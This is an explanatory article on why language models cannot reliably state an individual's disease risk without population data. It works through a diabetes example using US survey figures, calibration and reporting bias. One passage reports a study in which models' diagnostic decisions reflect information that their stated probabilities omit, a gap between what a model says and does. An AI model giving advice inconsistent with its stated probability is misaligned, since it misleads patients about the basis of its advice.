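# Language models and individual disease risk: why a probability needs population data

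## What a question about individual risk asks for

People who wonder whether they are ill often ask a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed questions in ordinary language. Many want a number, such as the chance that they have diabetes or that they will have a heart attack before they are 70. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model will usually give a percentage when asked.

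Checking that percentage is harder than checking a date or a dose, because the person asking either has diabetes or does not, and no blood test can confirm "12%". The figure describes a group of people. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* gives the usual interpretation of a ten-year heart risk of 11%, which is that 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors as the patient will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. Likewise, "12%" is a correct answer to the diabetes question if about 12 in 100 people with the stated characteristics have diabetes. Statisticians call the group that supplies this frequency the reference class.

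### Frequencies in a population

The figure depends on how much the person has disclosed. The numbers below are invented and describe a town of 10,000 adults. Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres.

| Reference class | People | With diabetes | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 2,000 | 140 | 7% |
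| Women aged 40 to 49 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Women aged 40 to 49 with a BMI of 28 to 32 | 150 | 18 | 12% |

A woman of 45 with a BMI of 29 belongs to all four groups, and each percentage is correct for its group. The right answer is 7% if she gives only her age and 12% if she also gives her sex and weight.

The town's observational distribution is a full list of how often each combination of age, sex, weight and diabetes occurs there. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can reliably answer a question like this woman's without access to it. The distribution is called observational because it describes the town as it is, without anyone intervening. It does not show how far her risk would fall if she lost weight, which is a causal question.

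The 10% in the top row ignores every other characteristic, so it is a marginal probability, written P(diabetes). The 12% is a conditional probability, P(diabetes | woman, aged 40 to 49, BMI 28 to 32), where the bar means "among people with these characteristics". It is the number of people who have both the characteristics and the disease divided by the number who have the characteristics, or 18 / 150. Conditional probabilities require far more knowledge than marginal ones. Six age bands, two sexes and five weight bands make 60 combinations, each with its own frequency, and two more yes-or-no characteristics raise that to 240.

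Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. Incidence counts new cases over a period. If 90 of the town's 9,000 adults without diabetes develop it within a year, the incidence is 1% a year, while the prevalence is 10%. Someone asking "do I have it?" needs a prevalence, while someone asking "will I get it?" needs an incidence and has to specify a time limit. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, traces the number to a genetic testing company's website, which gave it as "up to 87%" by age 70 for women with certain mutations. The figure Jolie reported lacked both the age limit and the "up to".

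All the percentages so far are absolute risks, meaning probabilities. A relative risk is how many times higher the probability is in one group than in another. The woman's 12% is twice the 6% for women of her age in general, so her relative risk is 2. It would also be 2 if the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%, so someone who reads that extra weight "doubles the risk" can't work out the probability without knowing the baseline risk.

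Doctors call this quantity the pre-test probability, the probability that a patient has a disease before a test result is known. An error in it carries through to later estimates. For example, suppose a hypothetical test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people with a pre-test probability of 12%, it flags 108 of the 120 who are ill and 88 of the 880 who are not, so a positive result means a 55% chance of disease. If the pre-test probability is 6%, a positive result means a 36% chance.

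### Which group counts

The table stopped at weight, but it could also have included smoking, diet or family history. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any individual has an unlimited number of properties and so belongs to an unlimited number of classes, each with its own frequency. This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But suppose the town has good figures for women of this age and weight (12%) and for people with a diabetic parent (20%), but none for women in both groups. Reichenbach's rule then gives no way to choose between the two figures for a woman who belongs to both.

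Redefining probability doesn't help much either. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises under every main interpretation of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. In medicine, Jonathan Fuller has proposed reading probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual case. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations should guide the belief.

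Each person may have one true risk, which a group figure hides. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) sets out such a model, in which a group's risk is the average of its members' risks. The 12% would then be the average risk of 150 women, some perhaps at 3% and others at 40%.

Dawid doubts that anyone can determine those personal numbers. His example is the risk that a man called Sam will die within 12 months. One could keep adding facts about Sam and hope that the death rate among people who match him settles at some value, which Dawid calls the "deep" risk. There is little evidence that it would settle, and such evidence is hard to collect because each added fact shrinks the matching group, until it contains only Sam and the rate is either 0% or 100%.

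Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting from the forecasts. If a forecaster says "30%" on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. A stricter test requires the same match on any subset of days that the forecaster's own information could pick out, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Two forecasters with the same information who both pass every such test must, in the long run, give nearly the same probabilities. This is a strong result, but it holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the tests don't determine the probability for any single day or patient. The probabilities also depend on the information the forecasters use. Dawid writes in a footnote about objective individual risks that "there are no such things!"

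Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) agree in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, and they measured how far reasonable estimates can diverge. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the statistical method, how the measurements were handled, which of three hospitals the training data represented, and the random sample of patients. They then applied every model to the same 100 women. Even with 10,000 synthetic patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average and 99 at most. When only the random sample varied, the average span was 4 points, so larger datasets would not have closed the gap. The models still performed well across the whole group, and the researchers think such models are worth using because decisions based on them can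 benefit a population.

Some answers are still better than others. The woman in the invented town could defend 6% or 12%, depending on what she had disclosed, but not 36%, because no group that fits her description has that frequency.

### Ranking patients and stating their risks

Discrimination and calibration are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well risk estimates rank people who have the outcome above people who do not. Calibration is whether the outcome occurs in about 10% of the people given a 10% risk, and likewise at other levels. Estimates can be good on one measure and poor on the other. If a chatbot states a risk for each of ten imaginary patients and every figure is three times the true risk, the estimates are badly calibrated but still rank the patients in the correct order of risk.

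| Patient | Correct risk | Stated risk | Has the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | no |
| 2 | 12% | 36% | no |
| 3 | 14% | 42% | no |
| 4 | 16% | 48% | no |
| 5 | 18% | 54% | no |
| 6 | 22% | 66% | no |
| 7 | 24% | 72% | no |
| 8 | 26% | 78% | no |
| 9 | 28% | 84% | yes |
| 10 | 30% | 90% | yes |

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no outcome, every person with the disease is paired with every person without it, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the person with the disease has the higher estimate. Here the chatbot orders all 2 × 8 = 16 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Multiplying every risk by three does not change the order, so this error does not affect the AUROC.

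Calibration registers it at once. The stated risks average 60%, which implies six cases among the ten patients, and there are two. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE): they sort people into bands by stated risk, take the difference in each band between the average stated risk and the observed frequency, and average the differences, giving larger bands more weight. With all ten patients in one band the ECE is 0.40, where 0 is perfect. (Ten patients are far too few for a real test. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve.)

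The error matters once someone acts on the number. A doctor who treats everyone above 20% would treat five of these patients using the correct risks, but all ten using the stated ones. Something similar happened with two British risk calculators. A risk calculator is a published equation that turns a person's characteristics into a probability, and it is fitted to a population that researchers followed over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a check of the two equations, which predict ten-year heart risk, on 2 million patients. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 77.1% for QRISK2 and 77.6% for a version of the older Framingham equation, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

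Calibration matters more than ranking for someone who asks a chatbot about their risk at home, because they receive a single number and aren't being compared with other patients. A good ranking is more useful to a hospital that must decide whom to see first.

### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Researchers can read these probabilities if the developer makes them available. For example, they might ask whether a patient has diabetes, with A for "yes" and B for "no". The model might assign a probability of 0.01 to A and 0.03 to B, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.01 by the sum of the two, 0.04, gives 25%.

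When the developer hides the token probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers, a method called repeated sampling. This is slow and imprecise, since 100 repetitions can leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either side. The remaining method, which ordinary users rely on, is to ask the model for a percentage. Researchers call the percentage in the reply a verbalised probability.

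Wagner and Abend (2025) explain in *Express Your Doubts* why a token probability is the wrong kind of quantity. In its first stage of training, a model learns how often people write things, which differs from how often those things are true. Earlier research found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Later training rewards good answers, which moves token probabilities further from real-world frequencies. If 12% of women like the one in the example have diabetes, "no" is the most often correct answer to "does she have diabetes?" A model that answered as accurately as possible would therefore put almost all its probability on "no", so both its token probability for "yes" and the share of "yes" answers in repeated sampling would be near zero.

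The probability a language model assigns to a token can differ greatly from the probability of the event the token describes. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten times each to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" every time, with an average token probability of at least 0.998, even when the prompt specified a fair coin. When asked to roll a die, both answered 4 every time.

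A language model may well state the odds of a coin toss correctly but fail to match them when it simulates tosses. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this mismatch to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared describing with sampling on nine tasks about how human answers are distributed. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they described the distribution than when researchers sampled answers from them. The exceptions were mainly models built specifically to imitate human behaviour.

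That favours the verbalised probability, as do Wagner and Abend. They argue that when the question asks for a probability, the accurate answer is the probability, so training for accuracy no longer works against giving one. They add that current models often state poorly calibrated figures. The number is still generated text. A risk calculator's output is tied to a population because somebody followed patients and fitted the equation to what happened to them, and even then it can fail in a population with different rates. A model's "about 15%" has no such link to a population unless the relevant frequencies were in its training text and it can apply them to the person described. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, acknowledge that models may have learned general facts about prevalence from sources such as Wikipedia.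 Only a comparison with real patients can show whether a model can turn those facts into a figure for one patient.

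## A worked case: a 45-year-old woman asks whether she has diabetes

Plečko and colleagues illustrate their argument with a woman much like the one in the invented town. She has felt tired for some time and suspects diabetes. She tells a chatbot that she is 45, female and a non-smoker with a BMI of 29, and asks for the "baseline probability" that she has the disease. US survey data give an approximate answer, but calculating it requires several choices that a percentage alone would not show.

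The most useful source is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) conducts. Its staff interview a nationally representative sample of people at home, then examine them and take blood in mobile centres. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) reports that 15.8% of adults aged 20 and over had diabetes in the latest round, which ran from August 2021 to August 2023.

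### Diagnosed and undiagnosed disease

The 15.8% is the wrong starting point for her. It combines 11.3% of adults who said that a health professional had told them they had diabetes with 4.5% who had never heard this but whose blood was in the diabetic range. The woman presumably has no diagnosis, or she would not be asking. She therefore belongs with the other 88.7% of adults, and the share of them who have the disease is 4.5 / 88.7, or 5.1%. As a formula:

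P(diabetes | no diagnosis) = P(undiagnosed diabetes) / (1 − P(diagnosed diabetes))

The same calculation works for each group she belongs to. The last column and the undiagnosed share for women are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | All diabetes | Diagnosed | Undiagnosed | Risk for someone without a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 15.8% | 11.3% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Women | 13.7% | 9.7% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
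| Aged 40 to 59 | 17.7% | 12.1% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| BMI of 25 to 29.9 | 12.3% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

In every row, the prevalence of all diabetes is roughly three or four times the chance that someone without a diagnosis has it. The invented town's 12% would have the same flaw as an answer to this woman, because it includes women who had known about their diabetes for years.

This mistake is easy to make because the headline figure usually includes people with a diagnosis. The American Diabetes Association's *About Diabetes*, which summarises a CDC report of January 2026, first gives the total number of Americans with diabetes, which is more than 40 million, or 12% of the population. (The percentage is lower than 15.8% because the population includes children.) Further down, the page divides the total into 29.1 million people with a diagnosis and 11 million without one.

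Some surveys cannot be used to answer her question. The CDC's Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) interviews people by telephone and takes no blood, so it counts only people who already know they have diabetes. It counts everyone else as not having the disease. A language model that had memorised every BRFSS table could give her the rate of diagnosed diabetes among women like her, but not her own chance of having undiagnosed diabetes.

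*Diabetes prevalence and diagnosis in US states* used regression to relate blood results to age, sex, weight, ethnicity and insurance among NHANES participants who had answered "no" when asked about a diagnosis. An equation of this kind can estimate undiagnosed disease among people in another survey who were only interviewed.

### What counts as diabetes, and among whom

NHANES counts people as having undiagnosed diabetes if their fasting blood glucose is at least 126 mg/dL or their HbA1c is at least 6.5%. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

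Doctors apply a stricter rule to people without classic symptoms, who need two abnormal results, either together or on separate occasions (*Long‐Term Health Outcomes in Individuals With Confirmed Versus Unconfirmed Undiagnosed Diabetes*). *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* (2022) applied stricter definitions to NHANES data from 2017 to March 2020 and found that 1.23% of adults had undiagnosed diabetes if both tests had to be high. If one high result was enough, the share was 2.53% after a correction for how much a person's results vary from one test to the next. Because 11.7% of adults had a diagnosis, these shares equal 1.4% and 2.9% of adults without one, compared with 5.1% in the table.

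The survey years differ, but that explains little of the gap, because Gwira and colleagues estimated the age-adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed diabetes at 4.2% in both periods. So the definition affects the answer more than this woman's age, sex or weight does. One chatbot could reply "5%" and another "1.4%", and both could be right about the average American adult without a diagnosis.

The estimate also depends on the population used. *Socio-behavioral determinants of undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in middle-aged adults* found undiagnosed disease in 14.5% of middle-aged people attending outpatient clinics, while the NHANES figure for Americans aged 40 to 59 is 5.6%. A woman typing a question at home is better matched with the general population than with clinic patients, who are not a representative sample of the public.

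### How few people match her

Gwira and colleagues report figures separately by age, sex and BMI, so their tables contain no figure for women in their forties with a BMI just under 30. The reference class problem arises again because three figures could apply to her (4.4%, 6.4% and 3.1%).

One way to combine them is to assume that each characteristic multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, whatever the others are. The starting point is the 5.1% for all adults without a diagnosis. Being a woman multiplies it by 4.4 / 5.1, or 0.87, being 40 to 59 by 1.26, and having a BMI of 25 to 29.9 by 0.61. (Being overweight lowers the estimate because the average it is compared with includes people with obesity, whose risk is 9.4%.) The result is 3.4%. The difference between men and women in undiagnosed disease was not statistically significant, so one could also leave sex out, which gives 3.9%.

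The assumption is probably not exactly right. Her age band also covers 20 years, and she is in the lower half of it. Undiagnosed diabetes affects 1.3% of people aged 20 to 39 and 5.6% of those aged 40 to 59, so the risk at 45 is probably below the average for her band. *Prediabetes, diabetes, and folate status among United States women of reproductive age* provides a check against a younger group, since most of the women would have been under 45. It reports that 3.5% had a diagnosis and 1.8% had undiagnosed diabetes, which makes the risk for those without a diagnosis 1.9%. The published tables support nothing more precise than an answer of about 3%, with anything from 2% to 5% defensible.

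Why not simply count the women who match her? The individual NHANES records are public, so anyone with the skills can try, but few women will match. Suppose a survey round contains 60 of them and three have undiagnosed diabetes, a rate of 5%. The standard error, which measures how far such a rate typically strays from the true one by chance, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 60) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to about 14%. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 1,900 matching women, and every further characteristic, such as not smoking, makes the group smaller.

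This problem appears early in real analyses. The study of women of reproductive age pooled about nine years of NHANES data, but only 78 of its 3,731 women had undiagnosed diabetes. Its prevalence estimate of 1.8% has a confidence interval of 1.4% to 2.3% before the women are divided by weight. Even for all adults in the latest round, *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023* puts undiagnosed diabetes at 4.3%, with an interval of 3.3% to 5.6%.

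Pooling more years gives a larger sample but relies on older data. This is a fairly small problem for undiagnosed diabetes, whose age-adjusted prevalence has not changed significantly since 1999–2000, but a larger one for diagnosed diabetes, which rose from 5.9% to 10.1%. Another option is a statistical model that estimates each group's prevalence partly from data on similar groups. *Use of Automated Machine Learning to Detect Undiagnosed Diabetes in US Adults* describes one fitted to NHANES data from 1999 to 2020. Plečko and colleagues also use a fitted model to get the "true" frequencies when they test language models on combinations of characteristics, because simple counts would be too noisy.

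The woman also didn't mention her ethnicity or whether she has access to health care. According to *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults*, undiagnosed diabetes is more common in ethnic minorities and in people without such access. A chatbot might usefully begin by asking about both, and about when she last had a blood test.

### Adding the fatigue and a blood test

The 3.4% baseline doesn't account for her tiredness. We can include it using Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply with odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. We multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the new evidence is among people with the disease than among people without it.

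The ratio for fatigue is uncertain. *Underlying disease risk among patients with fatigue* (White, Zakkak and colleagues, 2024) compared 304,914 patients in England who had told their general practitioner about new fatigue with 423,671 who had seen one about something else. Within a year, 1.82% of the men with fatigue had a new diagnosis of diabetes, against 0.78% of the other men after adjustment for age, a ratio of 2.3. Among women the excess was less than one percentage point. Diagnoses over a year only approximate how many patients already had diabetes at the first visit. People who see a doctor about tiredness may also be more ill than tired people who don't.

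Tiredness is also common in people without diabetes. *Trends in Method of Diagnosis of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* cites an American survey in which 45% of respondents at high risk of developing diabetes reported at least one of the classic symptoms, which included fatigue. A likelihood ratio of 2 is a guess, but reasonable for an illustration.

Among 10,000 women like her, 340 have undiagnosed diabetes. If 40% of those 340 are tired and 20% of the other 9,660 are too, there are 136 tired women with the disease and 1,932 without it. Her probability of having undiagnosed diabetes is now 136 / 2,068, or 6.6%.

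Suppose she then has an HbA1c test. *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* compared HbA1c with glucose tests in 10,416 NHANES participants who had no history of diabetes. HbA1c detected only 25.9% of the people whose glucose tests showed diabetes, and it flagged 0.30% of the others. A positive result therefore multiplies her odds of diabetes by 0.259 / 0.003, or about 86, and a negative one by 0.741 / 0.997, or about 0.74. The glucose tests included one taken two hours after a sugary drink, so this definition of diabetes differs somewhat from the one behind the 3.4%. The figures below also assume that HbA1c works as well in tired women as it did in these participants.

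| Starting figure | After fatigue | After a positive HbA1c | After a negative HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (half the estimate) | 3.3% | 75% | 2.5% |
| 3.4% (undiagnosed diabetes only) | 6.6% | 86% | 5.0% |
| 12% (all diabetes) | 21% | 96% | 17% |

The 12% in the bottom row comes from starting with all diabetes, diagnosed or not, and adjusting for her age, sex and weight as before. Its odds are 3.9 times those of 3.4%. Each step multiplies both odds by the same number, so the ratio is the same in every column, and evidence about the woman herself does not correct a wrong starting figure.

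This matters more after a negative test. If the test is positive, her chance of diabetes is either 86% or 96%, and she needs a second test to confirm it in both cases. If it is negative, her chance is either 5% or 17%, and a doctor who believed it was 17% would have much more reason to order a glucose test.

### Why risk factors do not settle the probability

Even detailed knowledge of diabetes may not be enough for the first step of this calculation. CDC's *La diabetes en los Estados Unidos* (2026), a leaflet in Spanish, lists being 45 or older, overweight, family history and physical inactivity as risk factors. The woman has at least two of them, but she can't work out a probability from the list.

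Relative risks also can't give a probability without a baseline risk. In the NHANES figures, people without a diagnosis have a 1.7% risk if their BMI is below 25, 3.1% if it is 25 to 29.9 and 9.4% if it is 30 or more. Compared with the lowest BMI group, the relative risks are 1, 1.8 and 5.6.

The missing information has a precise form. Write p₀ for the risk in the lowest group and RR for each group's risk relative to it. The risks in all the groups, weighted by the groups' sizes, must average out to the prevalence:

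prevalence = p₀ × (average RR in the population)

Calculating p₀ requires the prevalence and the share of people in each weight group. Suppose, for simplicity, that each group contains a third of the population. The average relative risk is then (1 + 1.8 + 5.6) / 3, or 2.8. With a prevalence of 5.1% among people without a diagnosis, p₀ is 1.8% and the overweight group's risk is 3.3%, close to the survey's figures. Requiring two high tests lowers the prevalence to 1.4%, and the same relative risks then give the overweight group a risk of only 0.9%.

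Ranking diseases by relative risk can also mislead. In the English data, tired women were 3.5 times as likely as other women to be diagnosed with iron deficiency anaemia within a year, and only 1.5 times as likely to have a urinary tract infection. Yet tired women had about one extra case of anaemia per 100 women and more than two extra infections, because infections are much more common to begin with.

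This supports the claim by Plečko and colleagues that a reliable answer requires the observational distribution, or at least the part of it that concerns diabetes in people like her. Without those frequencies, a model could learn every risk factor and published ratio and still give her a probability several times too high or too low. This does not show that models lack the frequencies.

### Looking the frequency up

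One objection is that a language model doesn't need to memorise these frequencies, just as a doctor doesn't memorise survey tables. If the chatbot can search the web, it can look up the NHANES figures when someone asks.

The objection is correct, but it is compatible with the argument, because Plečko and colleagues say that an answer requires *access* to the distribution. They also tested a version of the remedy by taking 11 tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had scored zero, meaning no better than an uninformed guess, and repeating them with web search switched on. It scored zero on all 11 again. They had expected an improvement and say the result needs further investigation.

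The diabetes case suggests one reason searching might fail. The tasks involved combinations of two to five characteristics, but published tables usually cover one at a time. A search for this woman's risk would probably turn up 15.8% for all adults, 17.7% for her age band or 12% for the whole population. All three figures are correct, but they include people who already have a diagnosis. The chatbot would have to detect this, find the undiagnosed share, divide by the right denominator and decide how to combine three tables. Eleven tasks with a single model are weak evidence about search in general, especially since the researchers chose tasks on which that model had already failed.

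Access to the underlying records would be much better than access to web pages. A system that could download the NHANES files and run code could select undiagnosed women of about her age and weight, apply the survey's sampling weights and count how many have diabetes. It would still have the problem of the 60 women, so it would have to pool years or fit a model, and it should report how uncertain the result is. The woman sees only a percentage, so she cannot tell whether it is based on survey records or the model produced it unaided unless the reply gives its source and reference class.

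### When a rough figure is enough

One could also reply that she does not need an accurate figure, because the sensible next step is the same whether her risk is 2%, 3.4% or 12%. She has to decide whether to have a blood test, which is cheap and carries little risk. The American Diabetes Association's 2004 guidelines recommended screening people at high risk every three years from the age of 45, and the CDC leaflet suggests talking to a doctor.

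The reply is persuasive for that decision, because a rough figure is good enough when every plausible value leads to the same choice. But the percentage is then almost unnecessary, since the advice to get tested would stand without it.

For other decisions, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three or four is of little use because the threshold lies within that range of error. British guidelines, for example, recommend urgent investigation for suspected cancer once the risk exceeds 3%, as White and colleagues note. The woman also wants to know why she is tired. In the English study, women with new fatigue had a larger excess of depression and of thyroid disorders than of diabetes. A reply that put her chance of diabetes at 12% or 21% might lead her to stop looking for other explanations too soon.

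People who ask a chatbot about their risk often get advice along with a probability, and the two may not agree. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several models for the probability that a patient had a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the same models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflected all the information behind the decision, knowing the decision too would not help predict who was ill. It did help for every model and disease they tested, though often very little. In the diabetes task, adding the decision reduced the prediction error by less than 1% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, but by between 21% and 39% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. Llama 4 Scout's decisions therefore reflected information about the patients that its probabilities left out. Even someone who needs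 only a rough figure cannot assume that the advice from such a model follows from the probability it gives.

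## How often diseases appear in text and how often they occur in people

Without survey records or a search engine, a language model has to draw its figure from the text it learned from. That text mentions diabetes often, but the number of mentions is an unreliable guide to how common the disease is, because writers don't mention every case equally often.

People write about what is rare, alarming or newly studied, and leave out what everyone already knows. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls the resulting distortion reporting bias. In one of its examples, repeated in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), news text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. The models that described bananas as green had the same problem.

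Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with how often three large news outlets mentioned them. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people, the ratio was more than 18,000. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so another death from it is not newsworthy. Newspapers are only part of what models learn from, and these figures cover deaths rather than how many people have each disease. But medical journals also write about some diseases more than others, for different reasons.

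### A rare disease with more mentions

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 adults in the invented town have diabetes and two have a rare muscle disease. The local paper runs one article a year for every 50 people with diabetes. The two people with the muscle disease get 15 articles each, about fundraising, a drug trial and a dispute over the drug's price.

| Disease | People | Articles per person | Articles |
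|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Rare muscle disease | 2 | 15 | 30 |

Someone who knew the town only from its newspaper might conclude that the muscle disease was 1.5 times as common as diabetes, when diabetes is 500 times as common. That estimate is off by a factor of 750, the ratio between the two rates of attention (15 / 0.02). Reading more years of the newspaper would not correct the error, because both counts would grow in proportion.

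Ordinary text doesn't cover every case of a disease equally, and readers can't tell from it how much attention each case received. The amount written about a disease would be proportional to the number of cases if every adult wrote one account of their own health, all of the same length.

### Cross-Care: counting diseases in a training corpus

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch in The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text that developers had used to train models. They listed search terms for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three genders, then counted how often a disease term appeared within 250 tokens of a term for a group. The method is crude because it cannot distinguish "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells". A tool that might have separated the two was too slow for so much text.

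The researchers looked for actual prevalence figures for all 89 diseases but found most too inconsistent to compare. They kept 15 diseases for which the CDC's National Health Interview Survey gives rates by group. Some of their figures for men are below.

| Condition | Mentions near terms for men | Men affected per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 407,680 | 1,020 |
| Heart attack | 278,053 | 400 |
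| High blood pressure | 252,795 | 2,610 |
| Deafness | 28,061 | 1,850 |

Deafness is 4.6 times as common among men as heart attack, but heart attack is mentioned 9.9 times as often. Relative to prevalence, heart attack gets about 46 times as many mentions as deafness.

Differences in group size also contribute to the gap between racial groups. White people were the most-mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases, while Indigenous people have the highest rate for 10 of the 15 diseases with survey data. In The Pile, diabetes appears about ten times as often near terms for white people as near terms for Indigenous people, although the rate is 8.6% among white people and 23.5% among Indigenous people. White Americans greatly outnumber Indigenous Americans, so even a corpus with one entry per patient would contain more white patients. Turning such counts into a conditional probability requires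 dividing by the size of each group, which the counts do not include.

Chen and colleagues then tested what models had learned. They wrote ten sentence templates that described a disease as common in a group, along the lines of "diabetes patients are usually Hispanic in America". They filled in each disease and group, recorded the raw scores (logits) that a model turns into token probabilities, and averaged them over the ten templates. This gave a ranking of the groups for every disease. To compare it with the rankings from The Pile and from the survey, they used Kendall's tau, which checks each pair of groups:

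τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five groups make ten pairs. If two rankings put seven of those pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order, Kendall's τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on The Pile. At every model size, their rankings had a τ near zero with actual prevalence. The rankings usually matched the mention counts in The Pile somewhat better, especially for gender, but this match was also loose, and for gender it weakened as the models grew. The models did no better on the diseases that The Pile mentions most often.

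Models with more varied training data did not do better. Among versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, the highest τ with actual prevalence was 0.33 and the average was −0.06. Some versions had alignment training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In the largest Llama 2 model, several kinds of alignment training left the racial rankings almost unchanged. Training on human feedback and extra training on medical text changed the rankings but did not bring them closer to the survey.

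The models' rankings also changed with the language of the templates. Llama and Mistral models tended to rank women first in Chinese and men first in French. For race, they tended to rank Black people first in English and Spanish and white people first in Chinese and French. Disease rates in America don't depend on the language of the question, so at least some of these rankings must be wrong.

The comparison by race is flawed because "Diabetes patients are usually white" describes who the patients are, whereas the survey figures are rates within each group. White people are the largest group, so the sentence can be true even when their rate is the lowest, and a model with perfect information could therefore score badly. This flaw does not explain Llama 3's poor results. Its 70-billion-parameter version ranked Asian people first for all 15 diseases, although they are a small share of Americans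 and had the lowest rate in the survey for 11. It also ranked women above men for all 15, although men have the higher rate for nine. Its scores seem to have depended more on the words for the groups than on the disease.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Chen and colleagues also left out every model whose developer hides the token scores, including GPT-4. The newer work uses a test that needs only the model's written answers.

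### Invented patients

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 to make up a patient with a given diagnosis, 1,000 times for each of 18 diagnoses, and compared the patients with US data. GPT-4 exaggerated real differences. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but 97% of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were Black and 84% were women. Of its rheumatoid arthritis patients, 97% were women. It also described men much more often than women for COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect both at similar rates. Asking it to consider the prevalence in each group changed little, and asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease.

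GPT-4 may still have learned the correct shares. Asking for one typical patient encourages the model to describe the most common kind every time, like the simulated coin that always landed on heads.

The test also runs in the opposite direction from a patient's question. It measures P(group | disease), and the patient wants P(disease | group). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(disease | group) = P(disease) × P(group | disease) / P(group)

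Exaggerating one sex's share of patients could distort the estimated risk for both. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that about half of real heart failure patients are men, but 90% of the patients GPT-4 invented were men. If half of all adults are men, the true risk is about the same for both sexes. With the 90% share, the formula gives men 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times the overall risk and women 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times, so a woman's estimated risk would be about a fifth of its true value. This assumes that the risks a model gives are consistent with the patients it invents, which may not be the case.

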